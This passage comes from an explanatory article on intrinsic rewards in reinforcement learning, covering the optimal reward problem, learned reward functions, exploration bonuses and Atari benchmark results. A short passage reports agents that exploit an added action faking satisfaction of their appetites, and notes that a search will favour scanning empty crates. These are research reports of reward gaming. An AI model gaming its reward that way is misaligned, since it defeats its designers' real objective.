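where D is the drive. Charging from 20% to 40% reduces the drive from 64 to 36, for a reward of 28. Charging from 70% to 90% reduces it from 9 to 1, for a reward of only 8. The same amount of electricity is therefore worth more to a robot that needs it more. Letting the battery run down again costs the robot what it gained, so without discounting it can't profit by repeatedly draining and recharging. It could if the designer simply paid 1 for each percentage point of charge and took nothing away for losses.

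A robot's reward for keeping its battery charged is extrinsic by Oudeyer and Kaplan's definition because it depends on the battery and not on what the robot knows, even though it comes from inside the robot and helps to preserve it. Psychologists usually class food as extrinsic too. The test of purpose gives different results for different agents, because staying alive is close to being an animal's task, while a delivery robot charges its battery to deliver parcels.

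Besides setting the size of a reward, real hunger can change an animal's behavior before it receives that reward. Barto describes an experiment in which hungry rats learned to run along an alley for food. When the experimenter tested them without first depriving them of food, they immediately ran more slowly. They didn't need to eat while full to learn that food was now less rewarding. An artificial agent could do the same only if its state included hunger and it knew, or could work out, how a change in hunger affects the value of food.

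Curiosity can also have a target level. William Dember and his colleagues put rats in a figure-eight runway with horizontal stripes on the walls of one loop and vertical stripes on the other. The horizontal stripes looked almost constant to a moving rat, while the vertical ones kept changing. Rats that initially preferred the horizontal loop later spent most of their time in the vertical one, but rats rarely switched the other way. Given a choice between horizontal stripes and plain walls, the rats moved towards the stripes.

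Dember and Earl concluded that an animal likes slightly more complexity than it is used to, and that its preferred level rises as it learns. A designer could reproduce this by replacing h in the formula with the complexity of the robot's surroundings and 100 with a target that rises with experience. The reward would be intrinsic by Oudeyer and Kaplan's definition, although it would have the same mathematical form as the reward for hunger. The moving target also avoids the weakness Klopf saw in systems that seek equilibrium.

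An engineer can choose an extrinsic reward for a dishwashing robot, such as the number of clean and unbroken dishes, but *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (2026) disputes the common assumption that animals maximise extrinsic reward. On the paper's account, goals can emerge because they serve an intrinsic objective such as empowerment. For example, a robot rewarded only for having many actions available would learn to charge its battery, because it could do nothing with a flat one. Charging would then be a secondary reward learned from an intrinsic one.

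## Why can an agent do better on a reward that differs from its designer's objective?

Suppose a delivery robot can plan only two steps ahead, and the customer's door is five steps from the depot. The designer cares only about deliveries, so she gives the robot a reward of 10 for each one and 0 at all other times. No two-step plan from the depot reaches the door, so all the robot's actions look equally good and it wanders at random. If she adds a small reward for entering corridors it hasn't visited lately, the robot searches the building and gets within two steps of the door sooner. It then delivers more parcels, even though its reward no longer depends only on deliveries.

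In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) asked how to choose such a reward in general. Singh and colleagues developed their answer in the later paper that compares intrinsic reward with the products of evolution.

### The optimal reward problem

The designer starts with a learning agent A, a set R of rewards that it could use, a probability distribution P over the environments it may face, and a function F that scores its whole history. F is the designer's objective. Singh and colleagues call it fitness, because for an animal it would be reproductive success. The optimal reward is

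r* = arg max over r in R of E[F(h)]

which means the reward r with the highest average score. The average covers environments drawn from P and the histories h that agent A produces in them while learning from r.

Finding r* takes one search inside another. In the inner search, an agent spends its lifetime in one environment looking for behaviour with a high return on r. In the outer search, the designer compares rewards by starting a fresh agent with each one and scoring its lifetime on her own objective. Suppose the robot with the plain delivery reward delivers six parcels in one building and none in another, for an average of 3. The robot with the corridor bonus delivers five and four, for an average of 4.5. The designer picks the reward with the bonus because its average number of deliveries is higher, regardless of the returns that the robots collected.

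The two searches also capture different facts. A good reward reflects what stays the same across environments, for example that customers live behind doors, while the value function that the agent learns during its lifetime reflects what is particular to one building, such as which door a customer lives behind.

If R includes a reward that copies the objective, r* can't have a lower average score than the copy, because r* is by definition the reward in R with the highest average score. Only experiments can show whether another reward does better than the copy, and by how much.

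### Water and boxes

In the first experiment, Singh and colleagues put food in one corner of a 6 × 6 grid and water in another. The agent scored 1 for each meal. It couldn't eat while thirsty, and after a drink it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. They tried 3,240 rewards over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Each reward assigned a number to each combination of hunger and thirst.

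The agent scored nothing for drinking, but every reward that beat the best copy of the objective penalised thirst. The best reward gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry. The size of the difference between these values mattered, because some rewards made relief from thirst so attractive that the agent didn't eat often enough.

The second experiment used the same grid with two boxes in its corners. A closed box held food. When the agent opened a box, the box stayed half open for one step, and the agent could eat the food in that step before it escaped. An open box closed again with probability 0.1 at each step. In one version, food was available throughout a lifetime of 10,000 steps. In the other, the lifetime lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first half.

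Singh and colleagues tested about 54,000 rewards, which depended on the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes but not on its location. These were the best:

| Situation | Best reward, food throughout | Best reward, food in second half | Best copy of the objective, food in second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just fed, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just fed, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
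| Hungry, one half open, one open | 0.2 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

When food came late, the best reward function never gave a hungry agent a positive reward. Opening a box only cut the penalty for that step from 0.05 to 0.01, but that was enough to make the agent practise opening empty boxes for 10,000 steps, so it could eat as soon as food appeared. The reward that copied the designer's objective was −0.01 at each of those steps whatever the agent did, so the agent that used it had to learn about boxes after the food arrived.

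The best reward also led the agent to run back and forth between the boxes. An open box took ten steps on average to close, and the walk to the other box usually took fewer, so the agent ate more this way than by waiting. With the copy, it mostly loitered near one box. With some other rewards, the agent kept both boxes open even more of the time but missed meals.

Even the small penalties for being hungry mattered, because rewards that express the same preferences can produce agents of very different ability. These lifetimes had no separate episodes, so subtracting the same amount from the reward at every step doesn't change which policy is best, but it does change how the agent learns. The agent's value estimates began close to 0, and a penalty on each hungry step pushed the estimates for actions it had tried below those for actions it hadn't, so it explored. A copy of the objective that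 gave 0 for hunger did much worse, and Singh and colleagues think that was because it didn't encourage this exploration.

### The worm in the other corridor

The third experiment used a 3 × 3 grid whose rows were dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. The agent could see the worm only from the same square. When it ate the worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The score was the number of worms the agent ate in 10,000 steps.

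This agent built a model of its world by counting how often each action led to each result, and it computed the best plan under that model at every step. Singh and colleagues searched over rewards of the form

r = β₁ × (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. The second bracket is 0.5 for an action last taken two steps ago and 0.99 for one last taken 100 steps ago. These are the averages over 200 environments:

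| Reward | β₁ | β₂ | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the objective | 1 | 0 | 1.09 |
| None, so the agent acts at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

With the copied reward, the agent did far worse than one that moved at random. Before its first meal, every plan looked worthless, so it moved randomly until it came across a worm at the end of a corridor. Its model then contained a record of food only there, although the next worm was always somewhere else. Each time the agent went back and found nothing, its estimate of the chance of food there fell, perhaps from a half to a third and then a quarter. But the estimate stayed above 0, the estimate for the other corridors, so the agent kept going back.

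The agent planned poorly because it treated its current observation as a complete state, when it needed to remember which corridors it had checked since its last meal. The best reward didn't correct the false predictions of the agent's model, but it sent the agent into the other corridors by making actions it hadn't taken recently more attractive. Although the designer wanted the agent to eat worms, a meal added only 0.147 to this reward, less than a third of what the agent received for repeating an action from two steps earlier.

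### Compensating for limits

Singh and colleagues conclude that a major function of intrinsic reward is to compensate for an agent's limits. In the boxes experiment the limit was a short life, and in the worm experiment it was a poor representation of the world. Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, so it couldn't have helped the worm-eating agent, which got stuck by following the policy that was best under its own model.

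Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) turned this into a general conjecture in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*. They expect that in many environments, many kinds of limited agent will score higher on the designer's objective with some other reward than with a copy of that objective. They don't expect the other reward to make a limited agent outperform an unlimited agent that uses the copy. They expect an unlimited agent to gain nothing from a different reward, because it already gets the highest possible score with the copy.

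To test this, they varied how far ahead an agent could plan. They used the same corridors but let the agent see the worm, which was never more than eight planning steps away. An agent that planned zero steps ahead acted at random whatever its reward. One that planned at least eight steps ahead did as well as possible when its reward was a copy of the designer's objective. For agents that planned one to seven steps ahead, adding a reward for actions not taken recently helped greatly, in some cases as much as planning two steps further.

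Sorg and colleagues also repeated the hidden-worm experiment with an added agent that kept track of the corridors it had checked. This agent ate 0.115 worms per step. The agent without that memory ate 0.0745 per step with the best reward, 0.006 when acting at random, and fewer than one worm per 100,000 steps when its reward copied the designer's objective. The best reward therefore made up about two thirds of the loss from the missing memory, so a designer who could add the memory would do better to add it.

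An intrinsic reward that differs from the designer's objective might always help, even as agents improve. To be unlimited in this sense, an agent must not only plan very well but also weigh perfectly what it could gain by finding out things it doesn't know. No agent can do that in a world much larger than itself.

A helpful reward depends on the limitation it makes up for, so a designer who improves an agent can't assume that its old reward still serves her objective. If the worm-eater gained a perfect memory but kept its weights of 0.147 and 0.989, it would have good reason to tour the grid instead of taking the shortest route to the next worm.

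The same argument might explain why people enjoy things other than having children. Singh and colleagues cite the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that someone who fully understood how the world works would leave the most descendants by wanting only descendants, but that anyone else does better by also wanting food and sex.

### A difference of degree

The second conclusion is that intrinsic and extrinsic reward lie on a continuum. The same outer search produces both, and it favours a reward for anything that leads to a higher score. Singh and colleagues call a reward extrinsic when the rewarded behaviour leads to success fairly directly, and intrinsic when the connection is more distant. Sex is more closely connected to reproductive success than childhood play is, but neither is reproductive success itself. Barto, Singh and Lewis add in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that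 the complexity of the connection also matters.

The labels in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* show how hard it is to separate extrinsic from intrinsic reward. The paper describes the reward for water as extrinsic and the reward for opening boxes as intrinsic. Yet neither action adds to the score, and both are useful because the agent can't eat without them. The reward for water probably seems extrinsic because thirst is a bodily need, but that has nothing to do with how directly drinking leads to success.

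The continuum doesn't refute Oudeyer and Kaplan's definition, which depends on what a reward refers to. By that definition, the worm-eater's reward for actions it hadn't taken recently is intrinsic, because it depends on how the present action compares with a record of past ones. The reward for a half-open box isn't intrinsic, because it depends on what a particular signal means. Singh and colleagues can also explain why intrinsic rewards so often depend on the agent's memory and expectations. An agent has these in every environment, so a reward based on them can be useful even when the environments have little else in common.

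The continuum is a good argument against a sharp border between intrinsic and extrinsic reward. But Singh and colleagues offer no measure of how direct a connection is, so nobody could use the continuum to calculate how intrinsic a reward is.

### Learning a reward by gradient

Trying 54,000 rewards one by one is feasible only in a tiny world. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, instead evolved small programs that compute rewards, keeping the successful ones. In early results on the task with food and water, the best evolved reward beat the one from the exhaustive search. Adding irrelevant variables slowed the evolutionary search only slightly. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, adjusted the reward in small steps while the agent ran, but their method worked only for agents that plan by looking ahead.

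Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, extended the gradient approach to agents that learn. Their agent has a policy with parameters θ and an intrinsic reward with parameters η, and each is a neural network. The agent alternates between two updates:

θ′ = θ + α × (slope of extrinsic plus weighted intrinsic return, with respect to θ)

η′ = η + β × (slope of extrinsic return, with respect to θ′) × (slope of θ′, with respect to η)

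Here α and β are the step sizes. The first update improves the policy on the sum of both rewards. The second calculates how a small change to the intrinsic reward would have altered the new policy, and how that would have affected the extrinsic return.

Suppose η is a single number, the bonus for turning left. If raising the bonus by 1 would have raised θ′ by 0.1, and raising θ′ by 1 would raise the extrinsic return by 3, then raising the bonus by 1 would raise the extrinsic return by 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. With β = 0.5, the bonus goes up by 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. If raising the bonus by 1 would instead lower the extrinsic return by 0.3, the bonus would go down by 0.15. The intrinsic reward therefore changes only in directions that seem to help with the task.

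In each of 15 Atari video games, the agent with a learned intrinsic reward outscored the same agent without one, by more than 10% in nine of them. This comparison favors the learned reward, because Zheng and colleagues reported the best of several settings for it in each game but left the ordinary agent at its default settings. Their second test is more convincing because they didn't tune the method to each task. They trained five simulated bodies to move, giving extrinsic reward only every 20 steps. The learned reward improved performance in four and reduced it in one, a four-legged robot called Ant.

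They then trained the policy on the intrinsic reward alone. This worked about as well as using both rewards in three of the five tasks, worse in one, and better in another. The extrinsic reward still affected these policies, but only through its effect on η.

### Rewards that carry over to new agents

The 2018 method learns a reward for one agent on one task. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) returned to the original problem of finding a reward that works across many lifetimes. Each lifetime contained many episodes and started with a random policy, and only the intrinsic reward carried over from one lifetime to the next. The network that computed this reward took as input the agent's entire history in its current lifetime.

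In one test, the agent had a lifetime of 200 episodes to find and revisit a hidden goal, which stayed in the same place throughout. The learned reward favoured unvisited squares until the agent found the goal, and then favoured only the goal. An ordinary novelty bonus kept drawing the agent elsewhere after it found the goal. Nobody had programmed the network to reward novelty. It learned to do so only until the agent found the goal, because searching was useful in these environments and each lifetime had only one goal.

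In another test, the rewards for two objects swapped every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the learned reward for the agent's current habit became negative. This made the agent act more randomly, so it adapted quickly after the swap.

A designer could instead transfer the policy. A competing method that did this performed better when nothing about the agent changed, since its agent already knew how to move around while the others started from scratch. But when Zheng and colleagues swapped the left and right actions, and the up and down actions, the transferred policies did badly while the learned reward still worked. The reward also helped agents that had extra diagonal moves and agents that used a different learning algorithm. Sutton and Barto's distinction between what to achieve and how to achieve it explains this, because the reward depended on where the agent got to, not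 on which actions took it there. All of these tests used small grids, so they are weak evidence of whether the method would work for a large robot or a language model.

### Searched and machine-written rewards

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, tested how well rewards found by search work under conditions that were absent from the search. Twelve numbers described each reward. They set how much an agent gained from seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, or operating a door or box, and how quickly each event became rewarding again. Two search methods each tried 120 candidate rewards on two grid-world tasks.

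On a third task, which neither search had used, agents did better with the reward selected by the more sophisticated method than with the task reward alone, a novelty bonus, or the reward selected by random search. With that reward, they still solved the task in only 4 of 20 runs. With a handwritten reward based specifically on picking up keys and unlocking the door, they solved it in all 20. General rewards can transfer to new tasks, but a designer who knows what a task requires may be able to write a much better one.

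Metoyer also found that the best candidate reward's score fell from 0.707 to 0.587 when he trained new agents with that reward. A search that picks the highest of many noisy scores tends to pick one that is high partly by chance. So the reward it selects can be worse than a copy of the objective, even though the true r* cannot be.

He then gave new agents an action that set all their appetites to zero and rewarded them as if they had satisfied every one. The average success rate over training on one of the original tasks fell from 0.829 to 0.136, which was lower than with the task reward alone. The search had ranked rewards by how agents behaved without this action, so it could not penalize rewards that agents could exploit with it.

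Language models can now write candidate rewards as code. Metoyer writes that Ma and others used evolutionary search to improve such code and reported that it outperformed experts' rewards on most of their tasks. This widens the set R far beyond twelve numbers, but somebody still has to score the agents that learn from each candidate. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups Zheng's learned rewards with other two-level methods, in which the upper level adjusts the reward to improve performance on the true objective. Metoyer also describes how Oh and others searched for the learning rule instead of the reward. If such a search removes some of an agent's limits, intrinsic reward has fewer limits to compensate for.

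### One objective, another reward

None of these results contradicts the reward hypothesis. F assigns each history a single number, and the designer wants the highest average, so her preferences satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. In the experiments with food, a simple Markov reward of 1 for each meal expresses those preferences.

The results show that expressing a goal and teaching an agent to achieve it are separate tasks. Sutton's hypothesis describes goals as the maximisation of a "received" signal. The worm-eater's designer wanted to maximise meals, but the agent that ate the most received a signal that was mostly about something else. Pitis showed that a reward with the right best policy can still rank the other policies wrongly. The worm-eater is the reverse case, in which a reward that misstated the goal led a limited agent to behave better.

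This also qualifies Sutton and Barto's rule that a reward should tell the agent what to achieve and not how. Singh and colleagues think the rule remains good advice for anyone who writes a reward by hand, but their best rewards break it by including knowledge about how to get food. The outer search, however, tested each reward by how often the agent then ate. A designer who tested a reward of 0.2 per captured chess piece in the same way would have seen her program lose games and rejected the reward.

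The outer search works only if the designer can measure what she wants. If she counts scanned crates, the search will select the reward that gets the most crates scanned, whether they are full or empty.

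## How are intrinsic rewards computed, and how well do they work?

Searching for a good reward means training a new agent for every candidate, so most researchers write a formula instead. The formula measures novelty, learning or control, and the designer usually adds the result to the task reward. In two early examples that Barto mentions, both from 1991, Sutton gave agents an "exploration bonus", and Schmidhuber used an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to produce curiosity and boredom, changing only the source of the reward.

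### Visit counts and pseudo-counts

The oldest kind of bonus depends on how often the agent has done something before:

bonus = β/√N(s, a)

The bonus is β/√N(s, a), where N(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s and β sets the size of the bonus. With β = 1, the bonus is 1 when the count is 1, 0.5 when it is 4 and 0.1 when it is 100. The likely error in an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the bonus is large where the agent's estimates may still be far wrong.

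*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan et al., 2016) cites a proof that an agent with this bonus can lose only a limited amount by not yet knowing the best policy. It also cites a proof that no bonus smaller than β/N can guarantee this. At a count of 100, such a bonus is below 0.01β, and the agent may stop exploring too soon.

Counting fails when states hardly ever repeat. A delivery robot with a camera never receives exactly the same image twice, so every image has a count of zero. Bellemare and colleagues get around this with a density model, which estimates how probable an image is given the images so far. Let ρ be the probability of an image before the model learns from it, and ρ′ the probability just afterwards. The pseudo-count is

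N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

Suppose the model records only frequencies, and an image has appeared 2 times in 100. Seeing it again raises its probability from 2/100 to 3/101, and the formula gives a pseudo-count of exactly 2. A model that assigns similar probabilities to similar images might give an image it has never seen a probability of 0.02, then 0.03 afterwards. The pseudo-count is then 1.94, so the robot gets a smaller bonus for a new corridor that looks like one it has already seen.

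In a test on the game Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a road, the pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the real counts. But they started near zero for a new event, grew steadily with the real count, and stayed lower for the far side of the road (1,285 visits) than for the starting point (about 140,000 visits).

The weak point is the density model. According to *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), seeing an image must never make the model assign it a lower probability, or the pseudo-count turns negative. The model must also learn more slowly over time. If it always moved 1% of the way towards the latest image, an image that made up 2% of the robot's experience would keep a pseudo-count of 1.98 even after the robot had seen it thousands of times.

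### Prediction error

An agent can also learn to predict the effects of its actions and earn a bonus reward when its predictions are wrong. *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) tried this on 14 Atari games. The agents learned much faster than agents that explored by occasionally acting at random. In a game where the player has to resurface occasionally, the model was bad at predicting the effects of surfacing, so surfacing earned a large bonus and the agent learned to do it at the right time. On Q*bert, however, the bonus lowered the score.

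Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, predict a short list of features instead of every pixel:

bonus = (η/2) × ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Here φ(s′) is the list of features of the next state, φ̂(s′) is the prediction, and η sets the scale. If the agent predicts (0.2, 0.5) and gets (0.6, 0.2), the squared error is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25, and with η = 1 the bonus is half that, 0.125. The features come from a second network, which is trained to predict from two successive images which action the agent took. This training doesn't push the network to record things that the agent can't affect and that don't affect the agent, such as leaves moving in the wind.

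The test was a 3D maze of nine rooms, where the agent received a reward of 1 for finding a vest and 0 otherwise. From a start 270 steps away, the curious agent always learned to find the vest, while an agent without the curiosity bonus never did. VIME, another exploration method, averaged a score of 46.1%, but it used a different learning algorithm, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bonus. From a start 350 steps away, the curious agent succeeded in two of three runs, and a version that predicted raw pixels never succeeded.

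In Super Mario Bros., an agent that Pathak and colleagues trained on curiosity alone crossed more than 30% of the first level. It learned to kill or avoid enemies without being rewarded for it, probably because dying kept it from seeing anything new. It then reached a pit that takes a precise series of 15 to 20 key presses to cross. It fell in on every attempt, so it had no evidence that the level continued on the other side. When they continued training the agent on the third level, it got stuck at a hard point. Its predictions of everything before that point became accurate, so the curiosity reward disappeared and its behaviour slowly got worse.

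### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, replaced the prediction of the future with an artificial problem. One neural network, f, has random weights that never change, and it turns each image into a list of numbers. A second network, f̂, learns to produce the same numbers from the images the agent has seen:

bonus = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²

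Suppose f turns an image of a new corridor into (0.3, −0.7) and f̂ guesses (0.1, −0.2). The bonus is the squared error, 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29. After many visits, f̂ might guess (0.29, −0.69), which reduces the bonus to 0.0002. The numbers are useful, despite having no meaning in themselves, because neural networks make larger errors on inputs unlike the ones they trained on.

The method would fail if the learner copied f perfectly even on images it had never seen. To test whether this happens, Burda and colleagues trained a network mostly on handwritten zeros, with a varying number of examples of another digit. The network's error on new images of that digit fell as the number of examples rose, so the error does measure familiarity.

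When random network distillation (RND) fails, it is typically because it explores only nearby possibilities. The first level of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge has four keys and six doors. Each key opens any one door, and the player must open the last two doors to finish the level. The agent therefore has to save two keys by leaving two easier doors shut, although opening those doors would bring an immediate reward. RND's bonus for saving keys was too small to teach this, and the agent saved them only by accident.

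### Learning progress and information gain

Learning progress is the drop in an error, rather than its size. If eₙ is the agent's error on some event before an observation and eₙ₊₁ the error after it, the reward is

eₙ − eₙ₊₁

When reward is based on learning progress, a robot whose error in predicting the result of a lift falls from 0.9 to 0.6 gets a reward of 0.3. It gets nothing for a lift whose result it can already predict or can't learn to predict. Learning progress is hard to measure. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues knew of no practical way to compute it, and Burda and colleagues consider such methods computationally demanding and hard to scale. Learning also often stalls before it succeeds, and the robot gets no reward for persisting during a stall.

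Information gain measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs. If w(m) is the probability that the agent gave to hypothesis m before the observation and w′(m) the probability afterwards, the gain is

Σ w′(m) log [w′(m)/w(m)]

Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that a door is open 90% of the time or 10% of the time. It finds the door open, so the probability of the first hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the information gain is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2 ≈ 0.37. After the robot has found the door open four times in a row, the gain from a fifth time is less than 0.001.

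For a large neural network, the sum covers every possible setting of the weights, so programs have to approximate it. *Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Latyshev and Panov, 2023) describes how VIME does this by comparing the model before and after an update.

Bellemare and colleagues proved that, for suitable density models, the information gain is at most 1/N̂. A bonus of 1/√N̂ therefore encourages at least as much exploration as a bonus equal to the gain. Combined with the result about β/N, this implies that an agent rewarded only for its immediate gain explores too little to guarantee near-optimal behaviour. An agent that maximises the sum of all its future gains avoids this problem, because it will take an uninformative step to reach an informative one.

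### Empowerment and distinguishable skills

Empowerment measures control over the future. It is the largest amount of information that the agent's next h actions can carry about the state they lead to:

E(s) = max over p of I(a₁…aₕ; sₕ)

where p is a probability distribution over sequences of h actions and I is mutual information. If nothing is random, this is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. A robot at a crossroads that can step onto four different squares has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. At a dead end, where it can only back out or stay, it has 1 bit.

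The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length, so computing this reward also requires approximation. The reward can also favour useless control. For example, a television with 100 channels gives an agent holding the remote 6.6 bits of reward, and a robot that has found a well-connected crossroads has no reason to leave it.

Yu and colleagues describe methods that use the same idea to learn skills. The agent receives a label z, acts for a while, and earns a reward if a second network can tell from its behaviour which label it had. A common form is

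reward = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

where p(z) is the chance of guessing the label blindly and q(z | s) is the probability the network gives it after seeing state s. With ten equally likely labels, a network that is 80% sure of the right one gives the agent log(0.8/0.1) ≈ 2.08. The agent has to make its ten skills look different, but they needn't be useful. A robot could earn nearly the maximum of 2.30 by stopping at ten different spots in one corridor.

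### The noisy television

An agent rewarded for prediction errors can earn reward forever by watching a television that shows white noise, because the next image is always unpredictable. The same is true of watching a fair coin being tossed. If heads is 1 and tails is 0, predicting 0.5 gives the lowest average squared error, but that error is still 0.25 on every toss.

This happened by accident in one of Burda and colleagues' experiments. They had made Montezuma's Revenge slightly random by sometimes repeating the agent's previous action. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next image kept going back and forth between two rooms, because it could never predict whether one more step would take it across the border.

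The table shows the reward for watching one more toss after 1,000 tosses, and what happens with a screen of static that never repeats an image. Scale factors are 1.

| Reward | Next coin toss | Screen of static |
|---|---|---|
| Visit count | 0.045 | Stays at 1 |
| Prediction error | 0.25 | Stays high |
| Random network distillation | Near 0 | Falls if the network generalises |
| Learning progress | Near 0 | Falls to 0 |
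| Information gain | 0.0005 | Falls to 0 |
| Empowerment | 0 | 0 |
| Distinguishable skills | 0 | 0 |

A count handles the coin, which has only two outcomes, but not the static, where each image is new. A pseudo-count may do better on static if its density model treats all static as alike. RND handles the coin because the same picture of heads always produces the same target numbers, which the second network can learn. Static is harder for RND because the network has to generalise from one image to the next. Learning progress and information gain disappear once there is nothing more to learn. The last two rewards depend only on what the agent's actions influence.

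Rewards based on prediction error can also be made less sensitive to noise. Pathak and colleagues filled 40% of their agent's view with white noise. The agent that predicted learned features still found the vest every time, while the one that predicted pixels did much worse. This protection would probably fail if one of the agent's actions changed the TV channel, because the picture on the screen would then help reveal which action it had taken.

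The other fix is to train several models and reward the agent for the disagreement among their predictions. If three models estimate the chance of heads as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the variance is 0.06. After enough tosses they all predict 0.5 and the variance is 0, even though each still has prediction error on every toss. *From Psychological Curiosity to Artificial Curiosity* (2022) also recommends variance over a single model's error in environments with randomness.

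### The Atari record

Researchers have tested these bonuses mostly on Atari games, especially Montezuma's Revenge. Its first level has 24 rooms full of traps, and the rewards are hundreds of steps apart. Before 2016, most published agents averaged scores close to zero.

Bellemare and colleagues trained an agent with pseudo-counts that learned to pass through 15 rooms within 50 million frames and scored 6,600 points in one run. They also added the bonus to a different learning algorithm and tested it on 60 Atari games. The agent failed to do much better than random play on 15 games without the bonus and on 10 with it. The median score rose only slightly, because taking occasional random actions is enough exploration for most Atari games.

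In 2018 Burda and colleagues trained agents for about 2 billion frames on six games with rare rewards:

| Game | No bonus | Error in predicting the next image | RND | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
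| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |

RND beat the average human on Montezuma's Revenge without demonstrations or access to the game's memory. One run visited all 24 rooms and scored 17,500. Even an agent that received no points from the game found more than half the rooms. But RND's bonus made little difference on Gravitar and Solaris, and none on Pitfall!, where no agent found any positive reward. On Private Eye, an agent using pseudo-counts had already scored 15,806.

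Scores like these depend on the learning algorithm and the length of training as well as the bonus. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) isolated the effect of the bonus by testing each one with the same agent, Rainbow, trained for 200 million frames. On Montezuma's Revenge, pseudo-counts reached about 5,000 points, matching or beating the newer methods. On five of the six hard games, the bonuses did no better than occasional random actions, and on Gravitar they did clearly worse. On easy games, pseudo-counts lowered the score on all but one, while RND and Pathak's bonus at best left it unchanged.

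The comparison puts RND at a disadvantage, because it received a tenth of the training that Burda and colleagues gave it and used none of the other techniques in their paper. Ali Taïga and colleagues also tuned each bonus only on Montezuma's Revenge, so better tuning might have helped on the easy games. Still, their results are good evidence that much of the apparent progress came from stronger learning algorithms.

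Two later agents from DeepMind scored much higher. Never Give Up, which Badia and colleagues published in 2020, computes its bonus by multiplying two measures of novelty. One compares the current image with a memory of the episode, which is cleared when the episode ends. The other is RND, which measures novelty over the agent's whole lifetime. The agent learns a family of policies, from one that ignores the bonus to one that explores heavily. It averaged 8,400 points on Pitfall!, where earlier agents without demonstrations or handmade features had scored nothing.

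Agent57, from the same year, added a mechanism that learns which of these policies to use at each stage of training. It was the first agent to beat the standard human score on all 57 games of the usual Atari set. It needed nearly 80 billion frames, or about 42 years of continuous play. In 2022 Kapturowski and colleagues cut this to about 390 million frames, or 75 days, in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*. They changed many parts of Agent57, so neither result shows how much the bonus contributed by itself.

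### Sparse reward, dense reward and memory

*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) shows that whether a bonus helps depends on more than how common task rewards are. The Atari results suggest a simpler rule, that a bonus helps when task rewards are rare and gets in the way when they are common. The study tested two bonuses with six kinds of neural network, five with memory and one without, and trained ten agents for each combination.

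Both bonuses reward novelty within an episode. The first, E3B, compares the features of the current observation with those from earlier in the episode. If each feature simply marked one corridor, the bonus would be 1/(n + λ), where n is the number of times the agent has been there in this episode and λ is a small constant. The second, NovelD, pays only on the first visit in an episode, and only for a move to somewhere more novel:

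bonus = max(w(o′) − αw(o), 0)

Here w is the RND bonus for an observation. With α = 0.5, moving from an observation with w = 0.2 to one with w = 0.6 earns an intrinsic reward of 0.5.

In the most revealing task, the agent crosses a grid along an invisible path. A wrong step sends it back to the start, but the path stays the same, so it has to find the path by trial and error and remember it. These are the success rates for RetNet, one of the networks with memory, under four task rewards:

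| Task reward | No bonus | E3B | NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for reaching the goal | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| The same, with a small penalty for each wrong step | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| The same, with 0.1 for each step of progress | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| The same, with a tiny reward for re-entering known squares | 0.07 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

The last two rewards are equally frequent, but the bonuses have very different effects with each. Rewarding progress already teaches the agent to remember the path, so E3B only distracts it. Rewarding familiar squares teaches it nothing useful, so the agent needs a bonus as much as it does with a rare reward. The need for a bonus therefore depends on whether the task reward teaches what the task requires, not on how often the agent receives it.

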